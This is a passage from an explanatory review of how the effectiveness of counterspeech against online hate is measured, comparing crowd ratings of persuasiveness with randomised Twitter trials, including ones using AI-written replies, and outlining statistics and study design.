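| persuasive / not persuasive | reasonable / unreasonable |
| effective / ineffective | logical / illogical |
| convincing / not convincing | rational / irrational |
| compelling / not compelling | true to life / not true to life |

The eight answers were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91. This statistic differs from Krippendorff's alpha, because it concerns agreement between items and not between raters. For *k* items whose answers have an average correlation of r̄ with one another, it is approximately

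α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

With eight items, an average correlation of about 0.56 is enough to produce an alpha of 0.91. The scale is therefore much more reliable than the single statements in the Reddit experiment, but a high alpha does not mean that "logical" and "persuasive" are the same property, since a reply can be logical without persuading its reader.

Writers who had help from AI gave their replies average scores between 5.98 and 6.16, compared with 5.69 for those who wrote alone. Both groups were rating their own work, so they had an obvious reason to be generous. They also already favored the replies' position, because the researchers had screened out everyone who agreed that the risks of vaccines outweigh the benefits. The scale did not specify an audience, and the people who most needed persuading were not among the raters.

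Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure any effect on readers, but elsewhere they say that ordinary people's intuitions about effective counterspeech are accurate. They note that the writers gave higher ratings to longer replies with more factual claims, and that earlier research on political chatbots found information density to be important for actual persuasion. This makes the intuition plausible, but arguments about policy may work differently from replies to a stranger's post, and a sceptical reader may not finish a long reply.

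### Correlations across people

The best-known defence of perceived effectiveness is a review by Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. They combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude towards what it recommended. This correlation accounts for about 17% of the variation in attitudes.

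The figure includes a correction for attenuation, the tendency of unreliable measurements to make a correlation look weaker than it is. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. If both had a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.33 would become 0.41. The corrected figure estimates the correlation between perfectly reliable measurements, so a campaign that uses an ordinary questionnaire should expect the lower, uncorrected one.

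Ratings are more weakly linked to later behaviour. Seth Noar and colleagues reviewed six long-term studies of anti-smoking messages and found average correlations of 0.26 between smokers' ratings and their intention to quit, and 0.20 between the ratings and quitting behaviour.

These correlations show that people who rate messages highly tend to hold more favourable attitudes. People running a campaign want to know whether the message with the higher average rating has the larger effect, and it may not, even when the correlation is strong. In this invented example, three people see each of two anti-smoking advertisements and rate its persuasiveness and then their desire to quit, both from 1 to 7.

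| | First viewer (rating, wish to quit) | Second viewer | Third viewer | Average rating | Average wish to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement A | 2, 1 | 4, 3 | 6, 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Advertisement B | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 3 | 4 |

Across the six people, the correlation between rating and wish to quit is 0.83. But if the two groups were alike beforehand, advertisement B has the stronger effect even though A has the higher average rating, so a campaign that chose by rating would pick the less effective advertisement.

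One way this can happen is that people differ in how ready they are to change:

rating = appeal of the message + readiness of the person + error

later attitude = effect of the message + readiness of the person + error

A smoker who has already set a date to quit will probably find most anti-smoking advertisements convincing and will probably try to quit whichever one he sees, while a committed smoker will dismiss them all. Readiness to quit affects both how convincing people find an advertisement and whether they try to quit. The two are therefore positively correlated across people even if an advertisement's appeal has nothing to do with its effect, or if none of the advertisements has any effect.

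Li and colleagues' data show a pattern of this kind. Writers who thought their reply was more effective were more willing to post it in public. The groups with AI help rated their replies higher than the group without AI did, but they were not significantly more willing to post them. Based on the correlation, the expected gain in willingness was only about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, so the study may have missed it.

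The Reddit experiment avoids part of this problem because each worker rated all seven configurations, which leaves the difference in appeal between replies. That difference doesn't establish whether a more appealing reply also has a larger effect. Even the usual correlation across people would be unavailable here, because the people who rate the replies are not the people whose behaviour matters.

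### Picking the better of two messages

In a 2018 review, communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe examined whether ratings of persuasiveness predict actual persuasion. He collected 151 comparisons in which researchers had both ratings and a measure of actual persuasion for two messages. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of cases, which did not differ significantly from the 50% expected by chance. In 35 studies that allowed him to rank messages by both rating and actual persuasion, the average correlation between the rankings was −0.05, or practically zero.

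Persuasiveness is hard to predict partly because messages usually differ little in their effects. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story or to mention the opposing side. A typical choice made a difference equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Even the option that did better on average might well do worse the next time.

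Small differences are hard to measure as well as to predict. If the better message has an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations and 50 people see each message, their average attitudes will rank the two messages correctly only about 84% of the time. A pretest that appeared to be right in 58% of such comparisons would really be right in about 62%, or about 71% if the advantage were 0.1 standard deviations. The ratings may therefore be better than O'Keefe's result suggests, though on either assumption they would still pick the wrong message in more than a quarter of cases.

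Several health researchers replied to O'Keefe in the same year. Joseph Cappella defended perceived effectiveness as a reliable, valid and efficient measure. Noar and colleagues noted that the underlying studies varied greatly in their measures and designs, which makes a single overall figure hard to interpret. Kevin Davis and Jennifer Duke argued that the success of real public health campaigns supports using ratings to plan them. This support is weaker than it seems, because a campaign could succeed even if the rejected advertisements would have worked as well or better.

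Defenders also have evidence that judging a message effective leads to persuasion. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed two surveys of about 200 people each on messages that use fear, and the data fitted this order better than the reverse. However, people answered the questions about both at about the same time, so the order is inferred from a statistical model.

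Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, followed people over time in a randomised trial of advertisements against vaping. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which cites the trial as evidence against the critics, the advertisements that participants found more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. The trial is the strongest support for pretesting described here. It fully answers O'Keefe's objection only if it compares advertisements with one another, because a link between a teenager's own rating and later attitude could again come from readiness.

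The defence has a further gap for counterspeech. Judging a message effective may make a person more open to it, but here a crowd worker judges the reply and the author of the hostile post receives it. The worker's judgement cannot make the author more open to the reply, because the author never learns what the worker thought.

When researchers cannot measure behaviour, measuring attitudes is a better substitute than collecting ratings. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared effects within 317 studies of 22 message variations and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A researcher could therefore show different replies to randomly chosen groups of undecided readers and then measure their attitudes towards the targeted group. This would test whether the replies persuade bystanders, at about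 the same cost per person as a rating study. Testing whether they persuade hostile authors would still require hostile participants.

### Forecasting other people's reactions

The crowd workers may lack expertise. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues tested this idea in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024). They used survey experiments to measure the effects of 172 political messages about 21 issues, and asked members of the public and more than 1,500 people who work in politics to predict those effects.

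Practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would work. The public greatly overestimated how powerful the messages would be, while practitioners were more realistic. Once the researchers allowed for this difference, practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Long experience and knowledge of the issue did not help much either.

Of the public's two mistakes, overestimating every message does less harm to counterspeech ratings. It raises all the scores, as acquiescence does, so it has little effect on a comparison between two systems. Failing to tell the better message from the worse one damages that comparison, which is usually the reason for collecting the ratings. The political messages were short texts on familiar subjects for ordinary citizens, whose reactions are presumably easier to predict than those of a single angry Reddit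 user.

People also expect messages to affect others more than themselves, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. A worker could therefore give a reply a 4 for persuading its target even if it would not have persuaded the worker in the target's situation.

It is unclear how strongly this effect applies to counterspeech. Researchers have found it mostly for messages people consider harmful or manipulative. For messages people think are good to follow, such as health advice, it tends to shrink and sometimes reverses. Workers may also assume that someone who writes a hateful post is unusually stubborn, which would lower their scores. Researchers could measure the effect by asking the same workers whether a reply would influence them, people like them, and the post's author, then comparing the answers.

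Better questions would at least make the forecasts testable. Instead of agreeing or disagreeing, a worker could answer: "Out of 100 people who wrote a comment like this, how many would come back and be civil after this reply?" If researchers later posted the reply, they could score each forecast by its squared error:

error = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the author returned and was civil, and 0 otherwise. A worker who said 70 out of 100 gets an error of 0.09 if the author does so and 0.49 if not. Over many replies, the average error would show whether workers predict better than someone who always gives the overall rate. An answer of "4, agree" cannot be scored in this way because it does not correspond to any particular probability.

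### Ratings and change in studies of AI persuasion

In research on persuasive chatbots, the participants are usually the people the chatbot is trying to persuade, rather than onlookers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about the much stronger systems of late 2026.

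When a study offered a choice of outcomes, Hölbling and colleagues used the one closest to real changes in belief or behaviour, because they suspect that ratings of effectiveness exaggerate persuasion. Two of their 12 results still rest on such ratings alone, both from research on pro-vaccination messages written by GPT-3. These two contribute only 7% of the participants and probably do not change the overall result. But the tables list them under "attitude", next to measured changes in opinion, so a reader who saw only that column would not notice the difference. Only one of the 12 results concerns behaviour.

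Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, recorded ratings and changes of opinion separately. Each of their 24 participants had four conversations in virtual reality with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the participant's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to adapt its tone. Participants stated their opinion before and after each conversation and rated the chatbot's persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

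At first, both measures were higher with sensing. While participants did not know about the sensing, it raised the average rating from 2.33 to 3.75. Over the whole session, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without.

Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the chatbot could read these signals. Ratings then fell by about 1.6 points, but the amount participants changed their opinions did not fall comparably. The announcement always came at the same point, so something else about the second half could explain the lower ratings, and with 24 people the study could easily have missed a modest drop in persuasion. One participant called the chatbot's points "quite valid" but said they had not changed a strong opinion.

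If distrust of the speaker can lower ratings of the same argument, it could affect counterspeech studies that mention AI, as the Reddit experiment did. A worker who resented machine-written replies might have marked down a reply that would have persuaded someone who never thought about its origin.

Studies of charitable giving come closer to measuring behaviour. Wei and colleagues describe two in which researchers changed a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality. The changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it, but did not consistently change their donations. A charity that chose its chatbot by such impressions might therefore not raise more money.

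Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured real donations in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), and found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising them. That result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the AI's persuasiveness, so it is evidence that AI can persuade even if onlookers' ratings are unreliable. A machine-written reply may be more or less effective than onlookers expect. For counterspeech, the comparable measure is what the person who wrote the hostile post does next, which researchers can observe only if that person receives a reply.

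## Evidence on whether hostile users change their behaviour

Researchers testing whether a reply changed a hostile user's behaviour must first choose which change to measure. Chung and colleagues concluded from their review that findings about counterspeech depend heavily on the outcome measured. Studies have used at least five different outcomes.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | How it can mislead |
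|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Whether the post has gone after a few weeks | The author may delete it to avoid trouble and keep the same opinion |
| Silence | Whether the author stops posting in the thread, the forum or altogether | The author may have moved elsewhere |
| Non-hateful re-entry | Whether the author answers the reply without hate | The author may be hateful in the next thread |
| Less hate over weeks | The number or share of later posts that are hateful | The number can fall because the author posts less of everything |
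| More civil bystanders | Other people's comments, likes and reposts | Other people may simply have lost interest |

The number and share of a user's hateful posts can change in opposite directions. Suppose someone writes 100 posts in the month before a reply, 10 of them hateful, and 25 in the month after, 5 of them hateful. The number of hateful posts has halved, but their share has doubled from 10% to 20%.

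The empathetic AI replies in the Twitter/X trial by Bär and colleagues might have seemed promising to a researcher who measured only users' later posts, but would have seemed harmful to one who measured only whether users deleted the original post. Users who received one of these replies wrote an average of 8.18 hateful posts in the next two weeks, compared with 9.07 among users who received no reply, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only 3.74% of them deleted the original post, compared with 7.13% of users who received no reply, and that difference was statistically significant.

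Whether it counts as a success when a hostile user stops posting depends on the aim. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) examines whether new members of online hate communities stop posting there after they encounter counterspeech. It is probably good if they leave such a community, but someone who leaves an ordinary political forum may just have taken the same opinions somewhere else.

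### Predicting outcomes from past conversations

Hong and colleagues predicted the effects of machine-written replies because they considered it difficult and arguably unethical to post the replies and observe the results. From 39 Reddit forums likely to contain abuse, they collected conversations in which someone had answered a hateful comment with counterspeech, and recorded what people wrote next. They then trained two classifiers on pairs of hateful comments and replies. One predicts how uncivil the rest of the conversation will be, and the other whether and how the hateful comment's author will return.

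Their incivility measure comes from earlier work by Yu and colleagues:

S = wU − (1 − w)C, with U = Σ√uᵢ and C = Σ√cᵢ

Here uᵢ is the number of uncivil comments by user *i* after the reply, cᵢ is the number of civil ones, and w is the weight on incivility. The square roots make each further comment by the same person count for less, so insults from many people are worse than the same number from one person. Hong and colleagues set w to 0.8, which gives these scores for four invented conversations:

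| What follows the reply | U | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user posts four insults, and two others post one civil comment each | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Four users post one insult each, and two others post one civil comment each | 4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| One user posts one insult, and three others post one civil comment each | 1 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Nobody writes anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With this weight, four different people must post civil comments to cancel one insult. A thread with no further replies therefore scores better than a mostly friendly one with a single insult, a ranking many moderators would dispute. Hong and colleagues divided the scores into low, medium and high by their rank in the data, so a conversation with a "low" score was calmer than most others in these abusive forums but may still have been unpleasant.

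For re-entry, they looked only at direct replies to the counterspeech and recorded whether the hostile user returned with hate, returned without hate or did not return. When they used reinforcement learning to train a model to bring users back without hate, a hateful return earned 0 points, no return earned 1 and a non-hateful return earned 2.

Both classifiers were weak. The incivility classifier was right for 48% of the test conversations, while always guessing "medium" would have been right for 49%. Its predictions of low incivility were right only 32% of the time. The re-entry classifier was right 51% of the time. Always guessing a non-hateful return would have been right about 49% of the time, judging from the scores Hong and colleagues report for that strategy.

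Hong and colleagues defend the classifiers as a way to compare replies. In the earlier work, similar models had to pick which of two replies to a hateful comment led to the more civil conversation. They scored 0.66 to 0.75 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. This performance is useful but far from reliable. People wrote the replies in that test, so the models may do worse on machine-written replies in a different style.

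Better classifiers would not remove selection bias, because people chose which posts to answer and how, so the past replies were not assigned at random. Suppose 50% of people who write mild posts return and post civilly, compared with 10% of people who write vicious posts, whatever reply they get. If 100 polite replies go to 80 mild and 20 vicious posts, 42 people return and post civilly. If 100 sharp replies go to 20 mild and 80 vicious posts, only 18 do. Politeness would look more than twice as effective even though it had no effect.

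A classifier that reads the post can account for some of this, such as how vicious the post is, but it has no information about whether the author was drunk or whether the two people have argued for years. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the conversation's context and the users' positions and identities also affect the outcome.

Another approach is matching, which compares different replies in otherwise similar situations. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* used it, together with analyses of change over time, on more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter from 2015 onwards. Simple opinions without insults, even ones not based on facts, were followed by the least hate, toxicity and extremity. But matching accounts only for differences that researchers have measured. If people tend to offer simple opinions when an argument is already becoming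 less hostile, and the data do not show that change, the analysis will wrongly attribute it to the opinions.

### Predicted civility and rated effectiveness

Hong and colleagues also asked their two graduate assistants whether each reply was effective, meaning likely to stop the spread of hate and encourage constructive conversation. Their judgements were almost the reverse of the classifier's.

| Method | Predicted to lead to low incivility | Rated effective |
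|---|---|---|
| Prompting, best of ten candidates | 86% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on CONAN | 23% | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 72% |

The 86% is inflated because the classifier that scored the prompted replies had also picked them from the ten candidates. With the same model and prompt, the figure was 54% with one candidate and 81% with five, so selecting from ten added 32 percentage points. Some of that gain may be real, but the classifier's high scores for replies it selected are poor evidence of it. The reinforcement learning figure has a similar problem, since the classifier supplied the rewards during training.

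Another result casts doubt on the predictions. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the model on real Reddit replies that were followed by low incivility. The classifier predicted low incivility for only 18% of the fine-tuned model's replies, compared with 23% for the original model when it was given no instruction about outcomes. Either the fine-tuned model did not learn what the successful Reddit replies had in common, or the classifier did not detect it.

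The predictions also suggest that choosing replies to improve one outcome can worsen another. When Hong and colleagues prompted for replies that would bring the author back constructively, and used the re-entry classifier to choose among ten candidates, the predicted rate of non-hateful return was 86%. But the incivility classifier predicted high incivility for 31% of those conversations, compared with 3% when they prompted and selected for civility. A reply that draws the author back may keep an argument going among other people, but the classifiers are weak, so these figures are only suggestive.

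The human ratings cover only 50 replies per method, and the two assistants who gave them agreed about effectiveness just 64% of the time before discussion. They would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance if each had called a random 69% of replies effective, the average in the final results. They judged 27 replies from prompting and 40 from fine-tuning effective. That gap is too large to attribute to chance in which replies were sampled, but two other people might have had different standards.

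The assistants had good reason to doubt that an angry Reddit user would read an essay with a title and an introduction, the kind of format that had also lowered the prompted replies' suitability scores. The classifier may have scored polite language highly regardless of format. Neither assessment could be based on how recipients reacted to these replies, so the disagreement does not show which method works better.

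### Randomised trials on Twitter

Random assignment solves the selection problem because it makes users who get a reply similar on average to those who don't. Munger ran one of the first such trials on Twitter (*Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, 2016), varying the sender of the reply. Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues varied the message instead (*Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, 2021). Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues compared several appeals to empathy (*Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, 2025). Only Bär and colleagues tested replies written by a language model. All four trials had a control group that received no reply.

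| Trial | Fieldwork | Users analysed | What the researchers varied | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munger | August–September 2015 | 242 | Apparent race and number of followers of the sender | Two months |
| Hangartner and colleagues | November 2020–January 2021 | 1,350 | Empathy, warning or humour | Four weeks |
| Gennaro and colleagues | November 2021–January 2022 | 2,102 | Three appeals to perspective, or disapproval | Four weeks |
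| Bär and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 2,664 | Empathy or warning, in a fixed or an AI-written message | Two weeks |

Munger varied the sender of a message to users who had aimed a racist slur for black people at someone else. He included only users who appeared to be white men or were anonymous. Every treated user received the same reminder that "there are real people who are hurt when you harass them". The accounts that sent it had a cartoon picture of a white or a black man, and either 500 to 550 followers or no more than 10.

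Only the white account with many followers significantly reduced use of the slur. The users it messaged used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group in the first week and 0.11 fewer over the first month. The effect was no longer significant after two months. Among the 84 users who showed a name or photograph, those messaged by the black account with few followers went on to use more slurs, but this subgroup had only about 17 people per condition.

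The results depended on who sent the message, which is a serious difficulty for rating studies. The words were identical in all four conditions, so raters who saw only the text would have had no basis for giving different scores. In the Reddit experiment by Cima and colleagues, workers did not know who would post the replies.

In a later trial, reported in *Don't @ Me*, Munger (2021) rebuked people in uncivil political arguments on Twitter in October 2016. Rebukes with a moral appeal reduced incivility more than those without one, so wording can matter too.

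Hangartner and colleagues replied to xenophobic or racist tweets within 24 hours, using empathy, warnings or humour. An empathetic reply might be "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this." The warnings were reminders that the user's friends and family could see the tweet. The humorous replies were pictures of animals with captions such as "It's time to stop tweeting."

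Users assigned to the empathetic message were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the tweet, and wrote 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over four weeks. They also wrote 91.6 fewer tweets in total, and the share of their tweets that was xenophobic did not change significantly. At least part of the drop in xenophobic tweets may therefore have come from people tweeting less overall, which Hangartner and colleagues mention as a possible chilling effect. Warnings and humour had no consistent effect.

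The evidence for empathy is moderately strong. A joint test across several outcomes was significant (p = 0.017), but after correction for testing six outcomes, the effect on deletion was just short of significance (p = 0.053) and the effects on later tweets were further from it (p = 0.112).

Gennaro and colleagues tested three ways of encouraging hostile users to empathise by taking another person's perspective. One asked users to imagine being a member of the group they had attacked. Another compared the attack with their own experience, for example "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter." The third told them how a friend or colleague from the group had reacted.

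Of the users who received one of these three messages, 8.7% deleted their tweet, compared with 5.1% in the control group. This is the strongest evidence of an effect on deletion in the four trials (p = 0.012 after correction). Of those who received a plain message of disapproval, 6.6% deleted their tweet, which was not significantly different from the control group. The xenophobic share of later tweets was 0.3% after the empathetic messages and 0.6% without a reply, also not a significant difference. The trial therefore shows that a short reply can lead some users to delete a post, but it provides little evidence that a reply changes what they write afterwards.

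Gennaro and colleagues also measured bystanders' reactions. Xenophobic tweets received an average of 0.9 likes after an empathetic reply and 2.0 without a reply. Part of this difference arises because the researchers counted deleted tweets as having no likes, but this would account for less than 0.1 of the 1.1 likes if the additional deleted tweets had been typical. Bystanders may have been reluctant to like a tweet that someone had publicly criticised. The result was not significant after correction (p = 0.080), so the evidence is tentative. *Echoes of Norms* (2026) examines bystanders' reactions to counterspeech by chatbots.

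The users who had posted the tweets wrote 418 answers to the counterspeech in this trial. Two researchers classed 13 as apologetic, 225 as neutral, and 180 as repeating the attack or insulting the account that had replied. Only 3% of the answers were apologetic, but more than half were not hostile. A worker predicting whether a reply will get a "civil" answer would have to decide whether a neutral one counts as civil.

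Bär and colleagues wrote five fixed messages for each strategy. For the other two conditions, Llama 3 70B, a 2024 open-weight model far less capable than today's best, wrote a short reply to each post. Staff checked every reply for tone and bias.

| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in two weeks | Change in average toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Fixed, empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
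| Fixed, warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| AI, empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| AI, warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

After adjustment for differences between users, the fixed warning reduced hateful posts by 1.03 compared with no reply (p = 0.022). It was the only reply with a significant benefit. The empathetic AI replies made deletion 2.89 percentage points less likely (p = 0.035). The fixed empathetic messages had a similar effect (2.62 points, p = 0.055), so the empathetic appeal probably caused the drop, rather than the use of AI.

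There is stronger evidence that AI replies did worse than fixed ones than that they made people more hateful. Users who received an AI warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received a fixed warning (p = 0.032). Empathetic AI replies increased toxicity by 2.80 percentage points compared with fixed empathetic messages (p = 0.048). Neither kind of AI reply significantly increased hateful posts or toxicity compared with no reply.

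Both claims are fragile. Bär and colleagues made 18 main comparisons and report no correction for multiple comparisons. None of the four significant results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which would lower the threshold to about 0.003. When they allowed effects to differ for paying subscribers, the difference in hateful posts between AI and fixed warnings was no longer significant (p = 0.107).

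The trial also cannot separate the effect of fitting a reply to the post from the effect of AI authorship, because AI wrote every specific reply and people wrote every fixed message. Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognised the AI and felt deceived. The content differed too. Fixed warnings mostly concerned the user's own interests, such as jobs, relationships and legal trouble. The three AI warnings that Bär and colleagues print all begin with the harm to other people and mention the user's reputation later. Someone who has just attacked Muslims may care more about losing a job than about discrimination against Muslims.

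### Why the trials disagree about empathy

Empathy increased deletions in the 2020–21 and 2021–22 trials but apparently reduced them in 2024. Warnings had no consistent effect in the earlier trial but produced the only significant benefit in the later one. Bär and colleagues suggest that Twitter had become more hostile in the meantime, which could make users less responsive to criticism.

The messages also changed. Hangartner and colleagues' empathetic messages were one sentence long and named the group the tweet had hurt. The fixed empathetic messages in the later trial referred to "people" in general and ended with appeals such as "Together, we can build a kinder world", which an angry user might well find preachy. The later warnings, on the other hand, raised the possibility of losing work or facing legal action, while the earlier one mentioned only friends and family.

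The users also differed in whom they attacked. Hangartner and colleagues selected attacks on immigrants and on ethnic or religious minorities. The posts that Bär and colleagues print include "JOE BIDEN IS A NAZI" and one that calls an investor a parasite. Asking for empathy with a minority makes little sense as a reply to either of those posts.

Bär and colleagues divided their users among five conditions, or about 530 each. With a deletion rate near 7%, groups this size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.4 percentage points. They would miss a 3.6-point improvement, the size Gennaro and colleagues found, roughly four times in ten. The trial may therefore have been too small to detect such an effect, although Bär and colleagues think this unlikely because it had more users than earlier trials.

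### Replies that backfired and replies that raters liked

In the Reddit experiment, crowd workers gave some contextualized replies higher scores than generic ones. The trial by Bär and colleagues doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies used "contextualized" and "generic" to mean different things.

| | Bär and colleagues | Cima and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Twitter/X | Reddit |
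| Model | Llama 3 70B | LLaMA2-13B |
| Generic reply | Fixed message by people | AI reply to the toxic comment alone |
| Contextualized reply | AI reply to the hateful post alone | AI reply that also used the thread or the author's earlier comments |
| Speaker | Apparently an ordinary user | A moderator, though workers did not know this |
| Outcome | Deletions, hateful posts and toxicity | Workers' judgements, including predictions of civility |

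The contextualized replies in the Twitter/X trial are most like the generic baseline in the Reddit experiment, because both came from a model that saw only the post. Replies that also draw on the thread and the author's history might work better, as the workers expected, even if a fixed human-written warning works better than either kind. No study described here has sent hostile users both kinds of AI reply.

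The difference in outcomes is an even greater obstacle to a direct comparison. Workers might have correctly judged which replies were more likely to get an author to return politely, even if those replies had no effect on deletions, or they might have been wrong. Cima and colleagues take the Twitter/X result as a sign that context does not necessarily help.

Bär and colleagues provide one small comparison between ratings and behaviour. In an online survey, 500 people were equally likely to recognise human-written and AI-written warnings as warnings, but the AI warnings did worse in the trial. Two sets of messages can therefore be equally recognisable to onlookers and still affect recipients differently. The survey did not measure how persuasive people found the warnings, so it does not show whether persuasiveness ratings would also have missed the difference.

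### A study that would test the ratings

To validate persuasiveness ratings, researchers need ratings and behaviour for the same replies. They must collect the ratings first, so that knowledge of the outcome cannot influence them. For each hateful post, they could:

1. write two different replies and have ten people rate both;
2. use a random number to decide whether to send one reply, the other or neither;
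3. record deletion, re-entry and later posts for four weeks, with coders who don't know which reply the author received.

The raters would have to work quickly, because Munger, Hangartner and Gennaro all replied within 24 hours and a reply that arrives a week late may have a different effect. Raters should also see the account that will send the reply, because the sender mattered so much in Munger's trial.

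Two replies to the same post allow a fair comparison. Let rᵢ be the average rating of the reply that author *i* received, and mᵢ the average rating of the two candidates for that author. Among authors who received a reply, the researchers could estimate

yᵢ = a + b(rᵢ − mᵢ) + eᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if the author deleted the post and 0 otherwise, and eᵢ covers everything else that affects deletion. If the candidates scored 3 and 4, the term in brackets is +0.5 or −0.5, depending on which one the researchers sent. Chance alone decides its sign, so milder posts or calmer authors cannot create a false relationship on average. If b is 0.02, a reply rated one point higher raises the deletion rate by two percentage points. The authors who received neither reply are still necessary, because otherwise the better of two harmful replies could look like a success.

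The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

authors, where p₁ and p₂ are the deletion rates in the two groups.

| Deletion after the lower-rated reply | After the higher-rated reply | Authors per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 8.7% | about 770 |
| 7% | 9% | about 2,900 |
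| 8% | 9% | about 12,200 |

The top row shows the difference that Gennaro and colleagues found between an empathetic reply and no reply. Two competent replies will probably differ less, and they found no significant differences among their three empathetic messages. To detect a difference of two percentage points, the study would need about 8,700 authors in three equal groups, more than three times as many as Bär and colleagues analysed. Rating each candidate reply ten times for the 5,800 authors who receive a reply would take 116,000 ratings, compared with about 67,000 rated replies in the Reddit experiment.

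**User loss** further raises the number of authors needed. Gennaro and colleagues could not use 339 of their 2,441 accounts (14%), mostly because Twitter had suspended them. At that rate, researchers would have to start with about 10,100 authors.

Losing users from the sample can also bias the result. Suppose a reply makes the angriest users set their accounts to private. The remaining users are calmer, so the reply looks more effective than it was. If 100 users receive a reply, 10 disappear and 8 of the other 90 delete their post, the true deletion rate could be from 8% to 18%. That range is much wider than the effects in question. Researchers need to check whether losses differ between groups and whether the conclusion holds under different assumptions about the missing users. Munger counted lost accounts as having stopped using the slur, then repeated the analysis as if they had continued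 at their old rate. The results were similar.

Researchers should also keep every author in the analysis of re-entry. If they compare civility only among those who came back, they lose the benefit of random assignment, because different replies may bring back different kinds of people.

Consent is hard to obtain in advance because people who know that researchers are watching may behave better, and those willing to join a study of their own hate speech are probably unusual. Bär and colleagues argue that users consent to public replies by accepting the platform's terms of service, but few users read the terms, and agreeing that strangers may reply is not agreeing to take part in an experiment.

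Bär and colleagues told users about the trial afterwards and let them withdraw their data, which 15 did. Munger did not tell users afterwards, because he judged it too risky to give his personal information to people with a record of harassment. A contact address at the university or its ethics board might reduce that risk.

All four trials involved deception. The accounts were made to look like those of ordinary users, with harmless posts, and Gennaro and colleagues bought about 900 followers for each of theirs. Researchers could avoid this by labelling their accounts as automated or as part of a research project. The label might change how people respond, but the results would be more relevant to platforms that intend to disclose their use of AI.

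The study would also need to send some replies that raters disliked, since ratings cannot be used to predict anything if they are all nearly the same. Researchers could limit harm by first removing replies that are abusive, false or biased. The result would then apply only to replies that pass such a check, and only to similar users and platforms. A forum's moderators may be best placed to run the study, because they already send such messages and could announce in the forum's rules that they test different wordings.

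## Agreement between raters and what averages can show

The validation study outlined above would compare authors' behaviour with each reply's average rating. This only makes sense if a different group of raters would have produced roughly the same average. Researchers usually report an agreement statistic as evidence of this, but most of these statistics describe single ratings, and an average can be useful even when the single ratings behind it are almost worthless.

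### Percentage agreement, alpha and kappa

Suppose Anna and Ben rate the adequacy of five replies in one study and five others in a second study.

| | First reply | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Anna | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Study 1, Ben | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Study 2, Anna | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Study 2, Ben | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

In both studies, the two raters give the same answer for three of the five replies, so percentage agreement is 60%. But in study 1 they largely agree on which replies are better, while in study 2 each rater singles out a different reply.

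Krippendorff's alpha distinguishes the two cases. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement, averaged over pairs of ratings of the same reply, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, averaged over all pairs of ratings in the table. If two ratings of the same reply are no closer than two ratings picked at random, the fraction is 1 and alpha is 0.

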